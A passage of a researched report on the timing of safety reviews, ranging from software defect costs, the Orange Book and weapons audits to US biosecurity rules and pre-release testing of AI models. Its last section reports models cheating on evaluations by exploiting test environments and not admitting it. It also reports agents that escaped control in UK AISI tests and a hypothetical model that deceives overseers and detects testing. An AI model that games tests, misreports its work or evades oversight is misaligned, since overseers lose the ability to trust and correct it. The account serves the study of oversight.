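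*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation back to that book or to works related to it. The companies' original data points are not available to check. One later paper listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were fictitious examples. The limited independent evidence is mixed. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that on large projects an error cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, to fix after delivery as early on. NASA's Johnson Space Center reported that certain non-critical errors took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

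Menzies and colleagues then tested the effect on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their work by the minute and recorded the phases in which each error arose and was removed. To get the time per error, the researchers divided the length of each review or test by the number of errors it dealt with. The table shows some of the median times per error, in minutes.

| Where the error arose | Fixed in the first review | Fixed in unit testing | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing |
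|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

(Unit testing tries each part alone, integration testing tries the parts together, and system testing tries the whole.)

The times in the requirements row rise, but individual times varied so widely that the rise could be due to chance. Only one increase passed the statistical tests. Errors from the planning phase took 8 minutes to fix in the requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing, a threefold increase that is far smaller than a hundredfold one.

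The study is good evidence against a general law of rising costs, but weaker evidence about security. Its records stop before delivery, so they don't cover what an error costs once customers have the product. The typical project involved six people, two months and 4,200 lines of code, which is far smaller than a fighter aircraft program. All the teams used the same management method, which puts a lot of effort into early reviews. The method came from the institute that employed two of the authors, as they disclose. The error categories don't separate security flaws from other errors, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation.

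Much of the burden of a security flaw found late falls on people other than the programmer. After ChatGPT Agent's release, OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in it within one business day, because the product ran on OpenAI's own computers. Fixing the flaws that Claude found in open-source software depended on volunteers and users, and most of the reported flaws still had no known patch in November 2026. That suggests the burden rises most sharply when the developer distributes copies. It may rise only modestly between design and testing, at least in small software projects.

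### Releases that nobody can take back

Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to favour technologies that people can correct. As Genus and Stirling explain, he wanted societies to keep alternatives available and to prefer options with a low "control cost", the cost of putting right a mistaken decision. Small units, short lead times and low fixed investment reduce this cost, while large plants that take years to build and depend on specialised infrastructure raise it. On this view, a society that can correct its mistakes cheaply has less need to foresee them.

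Liebert and Schmidt object that anyone who took his criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether. But the idea of control cost is a useful guide to where early vetting matters most. A developer can change an AI model that runs on its own servers for every user in an afternoon. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall it. The protein-design tools in the DNA screening study were already public and couldn't be recalled.

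Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a government may have far fewer ways to respond once somebody has stolen or leaked the weights of a powerful model. A model's protection against theft therefore needs checking before the model is valuable enough to steal.

If a release can't be undone, that is a strong reason to finish the review before it. A thorough review in the last month before release would be early enough, provided the developer is willing to postpone, so irreversibility isn't a reason to hold the review at the design stage.

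### The Orange Book

In the early 1970s, parts of the US military wanted computers that could hold secret files while serving people who had no clearance to read them. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service but had to classify a few of its missions. Commercial machines could not reliably separate classified from unclassified information. The Department of Defense first paid for its own research systems. In the late 1970s it turned to evaluating commercial products, as Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Lipner had reviewed the Orange Book's evaluation criteria before their publication in August 1983.

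The Orange Book was a certification scheme with fixed classes, from D, for minimal protection, up to A1, for a mathematically verified design. In the C classes, users decided who could read their files. From B1 upwards, the system itself enforced the rules, so a secret could not pass to an uncleared user even if the file's owner wanted to share it. Although this was a certification scheme, outsiders became involved unusually early. Government experts held informal technical meetings with suppliers' development teams while the criteria were still being written, and from 1985 evaluators and suppliers argued over what the criteria meant on a shared online forum.

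Officials expected suppliers to pass at C2 quickly, add the compulsory controls for B1, and then start on the really secure systems at B2 and above. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had passed at B2 or higher. Three products had passed at B1, and evaluators had completed 12 evaluations at C2.

Some of the delay came from technical gaps. An early draft had named IBM's security product RACF as a candidate for C2, but RACF received only C1 in 1984. People at the time attributed this to a missing control that stops new files from containing data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the control would slow the system too much. A competing product included it and received C2.

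Disagreements over wording were harder to settle. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and understood one another's terms, but other people carried out the evaluations. The final text also no longer named real products as examples of each class. Suppliers and evaluators disagreed about whether the rules for "named objects" covered the channels that programs use to exchange messages. One evaluator wrote on the forum that "security relevant" meant anything the evaluators felt might be relevant. Evaluators also insisted on detailed design documents even for the lower classes, saying they could not understand the systems without them. Suppliers hired people to write these documents, which helped the evaluators more than the engineers. The highest classes also posed mathematical difficulties. *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997) says that completely removing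 covert channels, hidden routes by which information can leak between programs, is infeasible in practice.

Commercial buyers had no use for compulsory controls, and government demand for the higher security classes was small. The Naval Research Laboratory tried out a military message system built on the underlying model and found it almost unusable. Designers could make such systems workable by exempting certain trusted programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the guarantee the rules were meant to provide. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of a market, and IBM gave its secure version of the Xenix operating system to a consulting firm.

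The government had already settled for a less demanding security class, C2, in the late 1980s. A 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The number of completed evaluations across all classes reached 17 in 1994. Most major suppliers built the C2 features into their operating systems, though Lipner thinks it is an open question whether they would have done so anyway. In the late 1990s, independent vulnerability hunters showed that evaluated products held up no better under attack than others.

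The criteria were based on an early forecast of what security would require, and much of it was wrong. The forecast predicted wide demand for compulsory controls. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* reports that the classes were also aimed at standalone computers, just before networks became normal. Early reviewers face Collingridge's problem as much as developers do, and those with authority can oblige a whole industry to build for the wrong future. The case is weaker evidence about open-ended searches for flaws at the design stage, because the evaluators spent much of their effort checking whether products had the required features and documents.

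### Weapon systems under development

For years, hardly anyone considered security when designing American weapons. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined results from tests that the Department of Defense ran between 2012 and 2017. When the report came out, the department planned to spend about $1.66 trillion developing its current major weapons.

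OODA Loop's *GAO vulnerabilities plague entire generation of U.S. weapons systems* (2018) reports that testers routinely found flaws that could defeat a weapon's mission in nearly all the systems under development. In one case, two people gained access to a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. The testers used fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed. Common causes included badly managed passwords and unencrypted communications. Programme officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

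One weapon kept out unauthorised remote users, though not insiders, according to Lygaas, who covered the audit for the news site CyberScoop. GAO cautions that each test covers a system as it was on a particular date, so developers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapon entered service. But the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, because the department had not tested every programme and its tests did not imitate the full range of attackers.

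A competent reader could probably have spotted an unencrypted link in a design document years before these tests, which needed a working system to attack. But most weapon designs had no such reader. The National Security Agency told GAO that it would advise a programme that asked, but it had no duty to review most designs. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) explains that the department had concentrated on protecting its networks and had paid much less attention to the weapons connected to them. GAO had already reported in 1996 that attackers had seized control of entire defence systems.

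According to Gidman (2018), in *Audit*, the department already knew about some of the flaws, but nobody had ever repaired them. An early finding does little good if the people in charge don't believe it. Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's similar worry that experts and officials committed to a technology escape criticism most easily where scrutiny is light or the people doing it are not independent. His example of expert error was a leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose work set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

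### Choosing the moment

A small calculation shows how visibility, savings and effort pull against one another. The value of looking at a given stage is

V = p × S − C

where p is the chance that a weakness exists and a reviewer can see it, S is the saving from repairing it then instead of after general release, and C is the cost of looking. All the numbers below are invented, and the money is in thousands of dollars.

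| Stage | p | S | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0.05 | 900 | 10 | 35 |
| Design | 0.20 | 800 | 30 | 130 |
| Prototype | 0.60 | 600 | 60 | 300 |
| Finished but unreleased | 0.80 | 300 | 80 | 160 |
| Limited release | 0.90 | 100 | 80 | 10 |

The prototype stage is the best time to look for the weakness. The chance of seeing it triples between design and prototype, while the saving from finding it falls by only a quarter. Between prototype and finished product, the chance rises by just a third and the saving halves. A middle stage is best whenever most weaknesses become visible before most of the saving is lost.

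The best stage to review changes if the saving follows a different pattern. Suppose it stays at 600 from proposal to finished product, which is roughly what the work of Menzies and colleagues suggests for a small software project. Reviewing the finished product is then the best choice, with a value of 400. Now suppose the product is a chip, and expensive factory equipment locks in much of the design before there is a prototype. If the saving drops from 800 at the design stage to 150 at the prototype stage, a prototype review is worth only 30, so the design review, worth 130, is the better choice.

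Developers can also review a product twice. If they repair everything visible in the prototype, and what they repair would have had a 0.8 chance of showing in the finished product, that leaves only a 0.2 chance of a weakness for the second review to find. The second review is then worth 60 before costs, so it loses money if it costs 80. It would pay for itself if it cost 40, or if the product had gained new parts since the prototype, as AI products do when developers add filters near the end of development.

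The formula assumes that somebody acts on the finding. If the chance of repair is only one half, which doesn't seem pessimistic given the weapons audit, the value of the prototype review falls from 300 to 120, because the review costs the same whether or not anyone repairs the weakness. When the possible harm is very large, the cost of a review hardly matters. With a possible saving of 20,000, even a 0.05 chance of spotting the weakness in a proposal is worth 1,000, far more than the 10 that the review costs. This is one reason research institutions screen some biology experiments before they start.

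### AI models before release

Developers find out what an AI model can do largely by running it, because it has no blueprint that would show its abilities. The four things a reviewer might examine therefore provide quite different evidence.

A training plan sets out the data, the behaviour that training will reward, the computing power and how the model will be tested. It should also show whether the model will have internet access during training and who will be able to copy the weights. A reviewer can find weaknesses in these arrangements while they are still easy to fix. But the plan is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. Wasil and colleagues assume that developers may be unable to limit progress to harmless abilities, because planning and software engineering are useful to both honest customers and attackers.

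During training, developers save copies of the model at intervals, and a reviewer can test these copies. If one can already break into a well-defended network, the developer still has time to stop the run or better protect the model against theft. A poor score is less informative, since further training may add the ability a month later. Comparing several copies shows how the model's abilities are changing. The reviewer can learn little about the safeguards, because most of them don't exist yet.

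A reviewer can measure what a finished model can do with its safeguards off and how well the safeguards hold when they are on. Most of the model's abilities are visible at this stage, but this is also when a delay hurts the developer most, because customers are waiting and rivals are close behind. UK AISI partly avoided this problem by attacking prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards months before the products came out.

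A model that only the company's own staff use leaves a record of real work. A reviewer can examine which systems it can reach, what it has done there and how closely anyone watched. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which such a review would matter a great deal. A developer puts a new model to work on AI research. Tests suggest that the model is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it, and that it can tell when it is being tested and find flaws in the software that contains it. The company goes ahead anyway because it fears that a less careful rival will overtake it. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in the government to tell. AI progress then speeds up until nobody can control it, all before the model has any outside customers.

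Wasil and colleagues present the story as plausible, not as a forecast, and acknowledge that researchers disagree about its assumptions. Their remedies would be useful even if the story never came true. Wasil and colleagues propose regular interviews by officials with staff at the leading AI companies, a hotline whose operators understand AI, and government auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The four groups that OpenAI admitted to its premises in November 2026 resemble these auditors in some ways, but they are private organisations working under agreements with the company.

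In summer 2026, agents under test at UK AISI acted against outsiders, which made the danger of early harm less hypothetical. Testing usually comes before release, so an agent with network access can harm outsiders before any customer has used it. For that kind of weakness, most of the benefit of early repair is lost by the first test run, even if the launch is far off. To prevent such an incident, a reviewer has to examine the test environment and its network connections while they are still being planned. The reviewer can test attacks on the model's filters later, once the filters exist.

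## Reviewing research before it is done

Once a laboratory has made a more dangerous virus, it can escape by accident or be stolen, whether or not anyone publishes the work. A review just before release suits many products but comes too late for an experiment like this, so reviewers have to judge the plan. Biologists and the agencies that fund them have done so since the 1970s. Most of the record comes from the United States and consists largely of rules that officials wrote in response to the latest scare and replaced a few years later.

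### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Nobody knew whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could make people ill. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

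They sorted experiments by their best guess at the risk and matched each class to a level of containment. Containment included physical measures, such as sealed cabinets and controlled air flow, and biological ones, such as bacterial strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They advised against a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of biomedical research, turned this scheme into guidelines in 1976. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee reviewed the riskiest proposals, and university committees handled the rest.

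The reviewers had no record of harm to go on, so they began with strict rules and relaxed them as experiments went ahead without trouble. This was sensible given how little they knew, but it depended on containment working while evidence accumulated. The Asilomar organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so the discussions dealt with accidents and offer few lessons about attackers.

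The guidelines apply based on the technique used, which has proved a poor guide to how dangerous the work is. A comparison table from NIH (2026) shows that they still cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at institutions that NIH supports. They do not cover a laboratory growing an unmodified deadly virus. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would also cover natural pathogens, toxins and other biological hazards. Comments closed in October, and NIH has not yet issued a final version.

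### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom passes from person to person. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The US government's biosecurity advisers examined the work only after the teams had made the viruses and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

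The advisers, a panel of outside experts called the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended in December 2011 that the journals print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments, though the board could not compel them to. In March 2012 it reviewed revised papers and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Board members had also heard that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains in birds, and officials had found no workable way to share the missing details only with people who needed them. Both papers appeared in full within three months. Separately from the American board's review, Fouchier had to obtain an export licence from the Dutch government.

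Even with the finished results, a third of the voters disagreed with the majority about Fouchier's paper. Reviewers of a proposal have much less information, but the proposal can still be changed. By 2012 the virus already existed, and the only question left was who could read about it.

Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work until January 2013, Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Meanwhile, the government began reviewing research at an earlier stage. In the week of the board's votes, it announced a policy requiring federal agencies to examine both proposals and current projects for "dual-use research of concern". The policy covered federally funded studies of 15 pathogens and toxins, according to Akst in *Risky Research Review*. To be of concern, a study also had to be likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible.

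### The pause and the 2017 review

In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The pause covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service (2025) attributes the pause partly to a series of safety lapses at government laboratories, separate from the ferret experiments. It initially affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions, which suggests that the pause had covered a good deal of work that officials, on closer review, wanted to continue.

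The pause ended in December 2017, when NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services, issued rules for deciding what to fund. If NIH staff thought a proposal was likely to create an enhanced version of a potential pandemic pathogen, they referred it to a committee in the department. The committee advised the funding agency, which made the decision. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klotz and Koblentz wrote that they thought the rules' principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

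By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. This could mean that few scientists proposed dangerous work, or that the dangerous proposals never reached the committee. The rules gave some reason to suspect the second, because they exempted vaccine development and the surveillance of natural outbreaks, and applied only to pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly deadly. The virus that causes Covid has killed millions of people, though only a small share of those it infects. For this reason, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported, the biosecurity board's draft advice would extend review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate.

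### The rules since 2024

The government took up much of that advice in May 2024. Its new policy combined the rules on dual-use research with those on enhanced pathogens and covered more experiments. It was still narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Researchers had to identify risky work, their institutions checked it, and the funding agency decided. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter rules since the H5N1 experiments, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted how little the public would learn about the projects.

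The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace it and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for work on biological agents if the work aims at, produces or carries a "substantial risk" of producing any of seven outcomes, and serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a wider range of hosts and the revival of an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

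Research that could *potentially* produce one of the outcomes can still receive money after a review:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the proposal might qualify.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering funding it, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, including changes to the experiment.
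4. A new federal review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The agency decides.

Funding agencies still decide whether to follow the new body's recommendations, so NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, was only partly right when he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that they would no longer be able to assess their own work. However, the body may audit up to a quarter of the statements from researchers who reported no risk, which provides a check on the weakest step of the 2017 process. A Senate bill, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would go further and have an independent agency review proposed funding.

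Much of this system isn't operating yet. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, and another gives them 180. The shorter deadline passed on 17 November 2026. *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, includes items from that week but no such guidance from NIH. Projects that NIH had already suspended remain on hold until the guidance is issued.

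| Rules | What triggered review | Who reviewed | What fell outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 guidelines | Use of recombinant DNA | University committees, and an NIH committee for the riskiest work | Unmodified pathogens; institutions without NIH money |
| 2012 dual-use policy | One of 15 agents and one of seven effects | Funding agencies | All other agents; private funding |
| 2014 pause | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Officials considering exemptions | Other pathogens; private funding |
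| 2017 process | Likely creation of an enhanced pandemic pathogen | A health department committee, on referral | Contagious but less deadly pathogens; private funding |
| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents, or likely pandemic potential | Researchers, institutions and agencies | Private funding |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, if one of seven outcomes and serious harm could follow | Researchers, institutions, agencies and a new federal body | Most purely computational work; private funding, apart from a duty to report |

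Under all of these rules, the government's main way of stopping a project was to refuse or withdraw its money. The Federal Select Agent Program, a separate set of regulations, does bind private laboratories. It covers a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins and requires approval for a few kinds of experiment on them. Stopping any other privately funded work would take new legislation, according to a footnote in the 2026 policy. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report such work once a year, while those that receive none are only encouraged to adopt similar checks.

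American rules apply to research in other countries when American grants fund it. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", and 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, names China as one. The ban keeps American money out of risky work there, but the United States also loses a funder's right to demand information.

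### Predicting an unknown result

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that researchers can't necessarily predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. This is the hardest problem in reviewing proposals. A reviewer can see that a team intends to make a virus more contagious, but may not foresee that a change made for some other purpose will have the same effect.

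In 2016, for example, during the funding pause, NIH staff considered a proposal to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses under a grant for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know, which obtained the staff's emails, argues in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that the reviewers relied on assumptions when they should have checked further. NIH let the work proceed on the condition that the researchers stop and tell the agency if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent.

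In 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the combined viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original. It called the result unexpected and said the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, had failed to report it promptly. EcoHealth said it had reported the data. The viruses were only distant relatives of the one that causes Covid, so the episode doesn't explain the pandemic. The condition was a good idea because it did not require anyone to forecast the result. It failed, on NIH's account, because the agency depended on the researchers to notice and report the problem.

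The 2026 policy applies this kind of stopping rule generally. Researchers must keep checking their work, halt at once if it may have entered the banned category, and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. A researcher who doesn't recognise such an unanticipated result can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. But a stopping rule can't keep researchers from creating the first dangerous organism, so the laboratory's containment has to be good enough for results that nobody predicted.

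Prediction is also difficult because dangerous projects are rare. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that agencies receive 10,000 proposals, 10 of which would produce something dangerous. Reviewers who recognise 80% of the dangerous proposals and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones will catch 8 dangerous projects, miss 2 and hold up about 500 harmless ones. More lenient reviewers who flag only 0.5% of the harmless proposals but recognise just half of the dangerous ones will hold up about 50 harmless projects and miss 5 dangerous ones. Rewording the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reviewers can reduce both only by forecasting better.

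The policy's wording leaves plenty of room for either error. Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. But the policy never defines the "substantial risk" that puts a project in the banned category. For example, a proposal with a 10% chance of making a virus more transmissible could plausibly fall inside or outside that category. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch similarly told Reardon (2026) that the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive.

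### Lists or foreseeable outcomes

Officials have tried to limit the guesswork by listing the agents or experiments that need review. A researcher can check a list in minutes, two universities will usually interpret it the same way, and an auditor can tell afterwards whether somebody ignored it. Reviewers also have less to predict, because they use the listed category as a proxy for danger.

However, lists go out of date, and they can lead people to treat anything unlisted as safe. The 15 agents in the 2012 policy included no coronaviruses, although SARS had killed nearly 800 people less than a decade earlier. A list of agents can also subject harmless work to review, because many experiments on a dangerous microbe do not make it more dangerous.

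In principle, judging a project by its foreseeable outcome avoids both faults. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the 2026 policy as shifting the focus from a limited list of pathogens to the likely consequences of research. The policy covers a newly discovered virus immediately, so a committee does not have to add it to a list first.

The change is smaller in practice than it sounds. The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, which applied only to the 15 listed agents. Without that list, they cover a great deal of ordinary biology. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a workshop where 45 biosafety officers, researchers and other staff discussed the 2024 policy. One participant said that people at the university altered the host range of fairly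 low-risk microbes "all the time", and that reviewing every such experiment with the common gut bacterium *E. coli* would be a lot of work. The 2026 policy excludes this sort of work only through its second condition, that serious harm to society could follow. Deciding which experiments need review therefore depends almost entirely on the vaguest part of the definition.

Workshop participants saw merit in both approaches. They wanted a list for guidance, but feared that people would approve anything not on it. It seems best to use a list to decide which proposals need review, and then to judge those proposals, along with any worrying ones the list leaves out, by their possible outcomes. Participants also suggested stating likelihoods in graded terms, as intelligence agencies do, and publishing real cases with an explanation of what made each one worrying. Results would still be uncertain,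 but each measure would make two institutions less likely to reach opposite verdicts on the same experiment.

### Delay and vagueness

Scientists object to more than the wording of the 2026 policy. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, argues that broad definitions and heavy penalties will hold back research the country needs for future outbreaks. Gronvall believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research generally. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

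The suspended projects partly support these complaints. According to 虎嗅网's translation, there are 40 of them, about half on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. Officials also stopped some antibody studies that did not use the pathogen itself. Some of this work has been on hold for more than a year awaiting the new rules, far longer than the 90 days that a review under them is supposed to take.

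Supporters of strict rules reply that a pandemic would do far more harm than a delayed grant, and that safer methods can provide some of the same benefits. Gillum and colleagues cite work by Lipsitch and others that proposes less hazardous substitutes for the most dangerous experiments. Virologists answer that substitutes often fail to reproduce the behaviour they need to study. This disagreement has to be settled one experiment at a time, which favours review over a blanket ban. The policy also allows a 30-day review for work that an emergency or national security requires, but this does little for basic research that might prove useful in a future emergency.

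Wolinetz (2024) defended the earlier American rules in Senate testimony. She acknowledged that each policy reflected the threat that was obvious when officials wrote it, but said that all of them took years of consultation and together formed arguably the world's most rigorous system. Both points seem fair, but years of consultation didn't make the 2024 policy clear to the people who had to apply it. The workshop participants could not tell what a plan for reducing risk should contain or what an inspector would look for.

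Vague rules do the most damage when a wrong guess carries a heavy penalty. Under the 2026 policy, a researcher who reports a harmless project loses some months, while one who fails to report a dangerous project may lose five years of funding. Cautious researchers will therefore report too much or choose another subject. Excessive reporting fills the review body's queue with harmless proposals. Changing subject leaves no record, so nobody can count the useful experiments that were never done.

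### Review in other fields

The European Union has applied a similar method outside the study of pathogens. *The governance of dual-use research in the EU* (Ulnicane, 2020) describes the Human Brain Project, which involved more than 500 scientists and engineers and received about €400 million from the EU. Applicants to the programme that funded it had to complete an ethics checklist, which asked whether anyone could misuse their results. Their answers became part of the grant agreement, so officials could later check and audit them.

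The programme also required research to focus only on civil applications. Applicants already know the purpose of their work, so this rule can be applied before the results are known, but it gives much less protection against misuse. The European Commission estimated in the mid-1990s that half of the projects under these programmes had a strong military dual-use dimension, particularly in aeronautics, information technology and materials.

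Grant conditions work for the Human Brain Project and for university virology because public money pays for the research. They don't bind a company that designs chips or trains AI models with its investors' money. To review the company's research plans, a government needs its consent, a law, or some other leverage, such as a large contract.

The Asilomar approach, which starts with strict containment and relaxes it as evidence accumulates, can work wherever an experiment stays in one place. An engineer can test a new radio in a shielded room, and AI developers can train and test a model on computers with no outside connection. Such barriers still need checking, as the agents that escaped control in the UK AI Security Institute's tests show. Containment ends once somebody publishes a model's weights or working attack software.

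Reviewers also have a second chance to catch dangerous work in biology, but not in software. The 2026 policy doesn't cover most purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, but it applies when a proposal involves making one. Making an agent requires laboratory work, and often a DNA order that has to pass the supplier's screening. A program that attacks other software needs no such step, so if a reviewer misses the danger in the plan, the first working version could already be used in an attack.

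## How a review is carried out and what a clean result proves

Reviewers of an unreleased AI model can run it hundreds of times and try to make it misbehave, whereas reviewers of a virology grant have to judge an experiment from its plan. One of the fullest public records of an AI model review concerns ChatGPT Agent, which CAISI, UK AISI and several private groups tested in 2025. Such a review has nine steps, and the reviewers usually go through the middle ones several times.

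1. Agree the scope.
2. Write the threat model.
3. Obtain access, often to a version with reduced safeguards.
4. Measure what the model can do.
5. Attack the safeguards.
6. Report flaws privately to the developer.
7. Repair them.
8. Test again.
9. Decide what to publish.

### Scope and threat model

The scope sets which version of the product reviewers will test, for which dangers and for how long. For ChatGPT Agent, human red teams covered biological misuse and prompt injection, the method behind agent hijacking. If the scope is too narrow, reviewers can do excellent work and still miss important dangers outside it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the two government institutes tested the biological safeguards with specific queries that the company supplied. Using the same queries in each round makes the results easier to compare, but the queries cover only the failures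 that the developer thought of.

OpenAI wrote its biological threat model with specialists in biosecurity and virology. It covers novices who want to make a known biological threat and experts who want to make or modify one. The group broke each route to a weapon into steps, then looked for steps that an attacker could not skip and where AI would help a great deal. They concluded that an attacker would need the AI model's help for weeks or months, which gives monitoring and account bans time to work.

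An error in the threat model carries over into every later step. For example, testers may assume that getting harmful help from a model takes long enough for a ban to stop the user. If a future model could give the same help in an afternoon, the ban would come too late, and the testers would have had no reason to check for this.

### Access with safeguards reduced

When a model refuses a dangerous request, a tester can't tell from the refusal whether the model could have helped. OpenAI therefore gave UK AISI "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack some of the usual guardrails. The institute also received the company's internal policy on biological misuse and could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check the product's answers. OpenAI switched off particular protections so testers could attack the others separately, and it disabled the system that bans accounts.

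CAISI works in a similar way. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the standards institute that houses it. Developers often supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, and their agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Inside access makes the findings harder to interpret, because an attacker who lacked inside information and faced the ban system would have had much more trouble finding some of the failures UK AISI found. It still seems better to give reviewers too many advantages than too few, because secrets leak and attackers improve.

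Testers can also end up testing the wrong version of a system. Early rounds of testing for ChatGPT Agent used an older OpenAI model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards. Those results were relevant to ChatGPT Agent only because the same attacks later worked on early versions of it.

### Measuring what the model can do

UK AISI measures an AI model's cyber ability in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a protected piece of data. In a cyber range, it has to attack a simulated network in many steps, as an intruder would.

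The institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises the results. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

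A month later the institute tested an updated build of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the new build finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. On The Last Ones, ten attempts are too few for the rise from three completions to six to show that the new build is better, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is firmer, because one genuine completion shows that a model can complete the range.

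An AI model's failure at a test task proves much less about its abilities than a success does. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a completed task sets a lower bound on a model's abilities, but a failed task sets no upper bound, because the model might succeed with better prompts, better tools or more time.

Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried it, for instance by exploiting the test environment instead of solving the task. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked. Rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model with web access may also look up the answer. NIST's new evaluation platform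 should make that harder because it grades models on exclusive data (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

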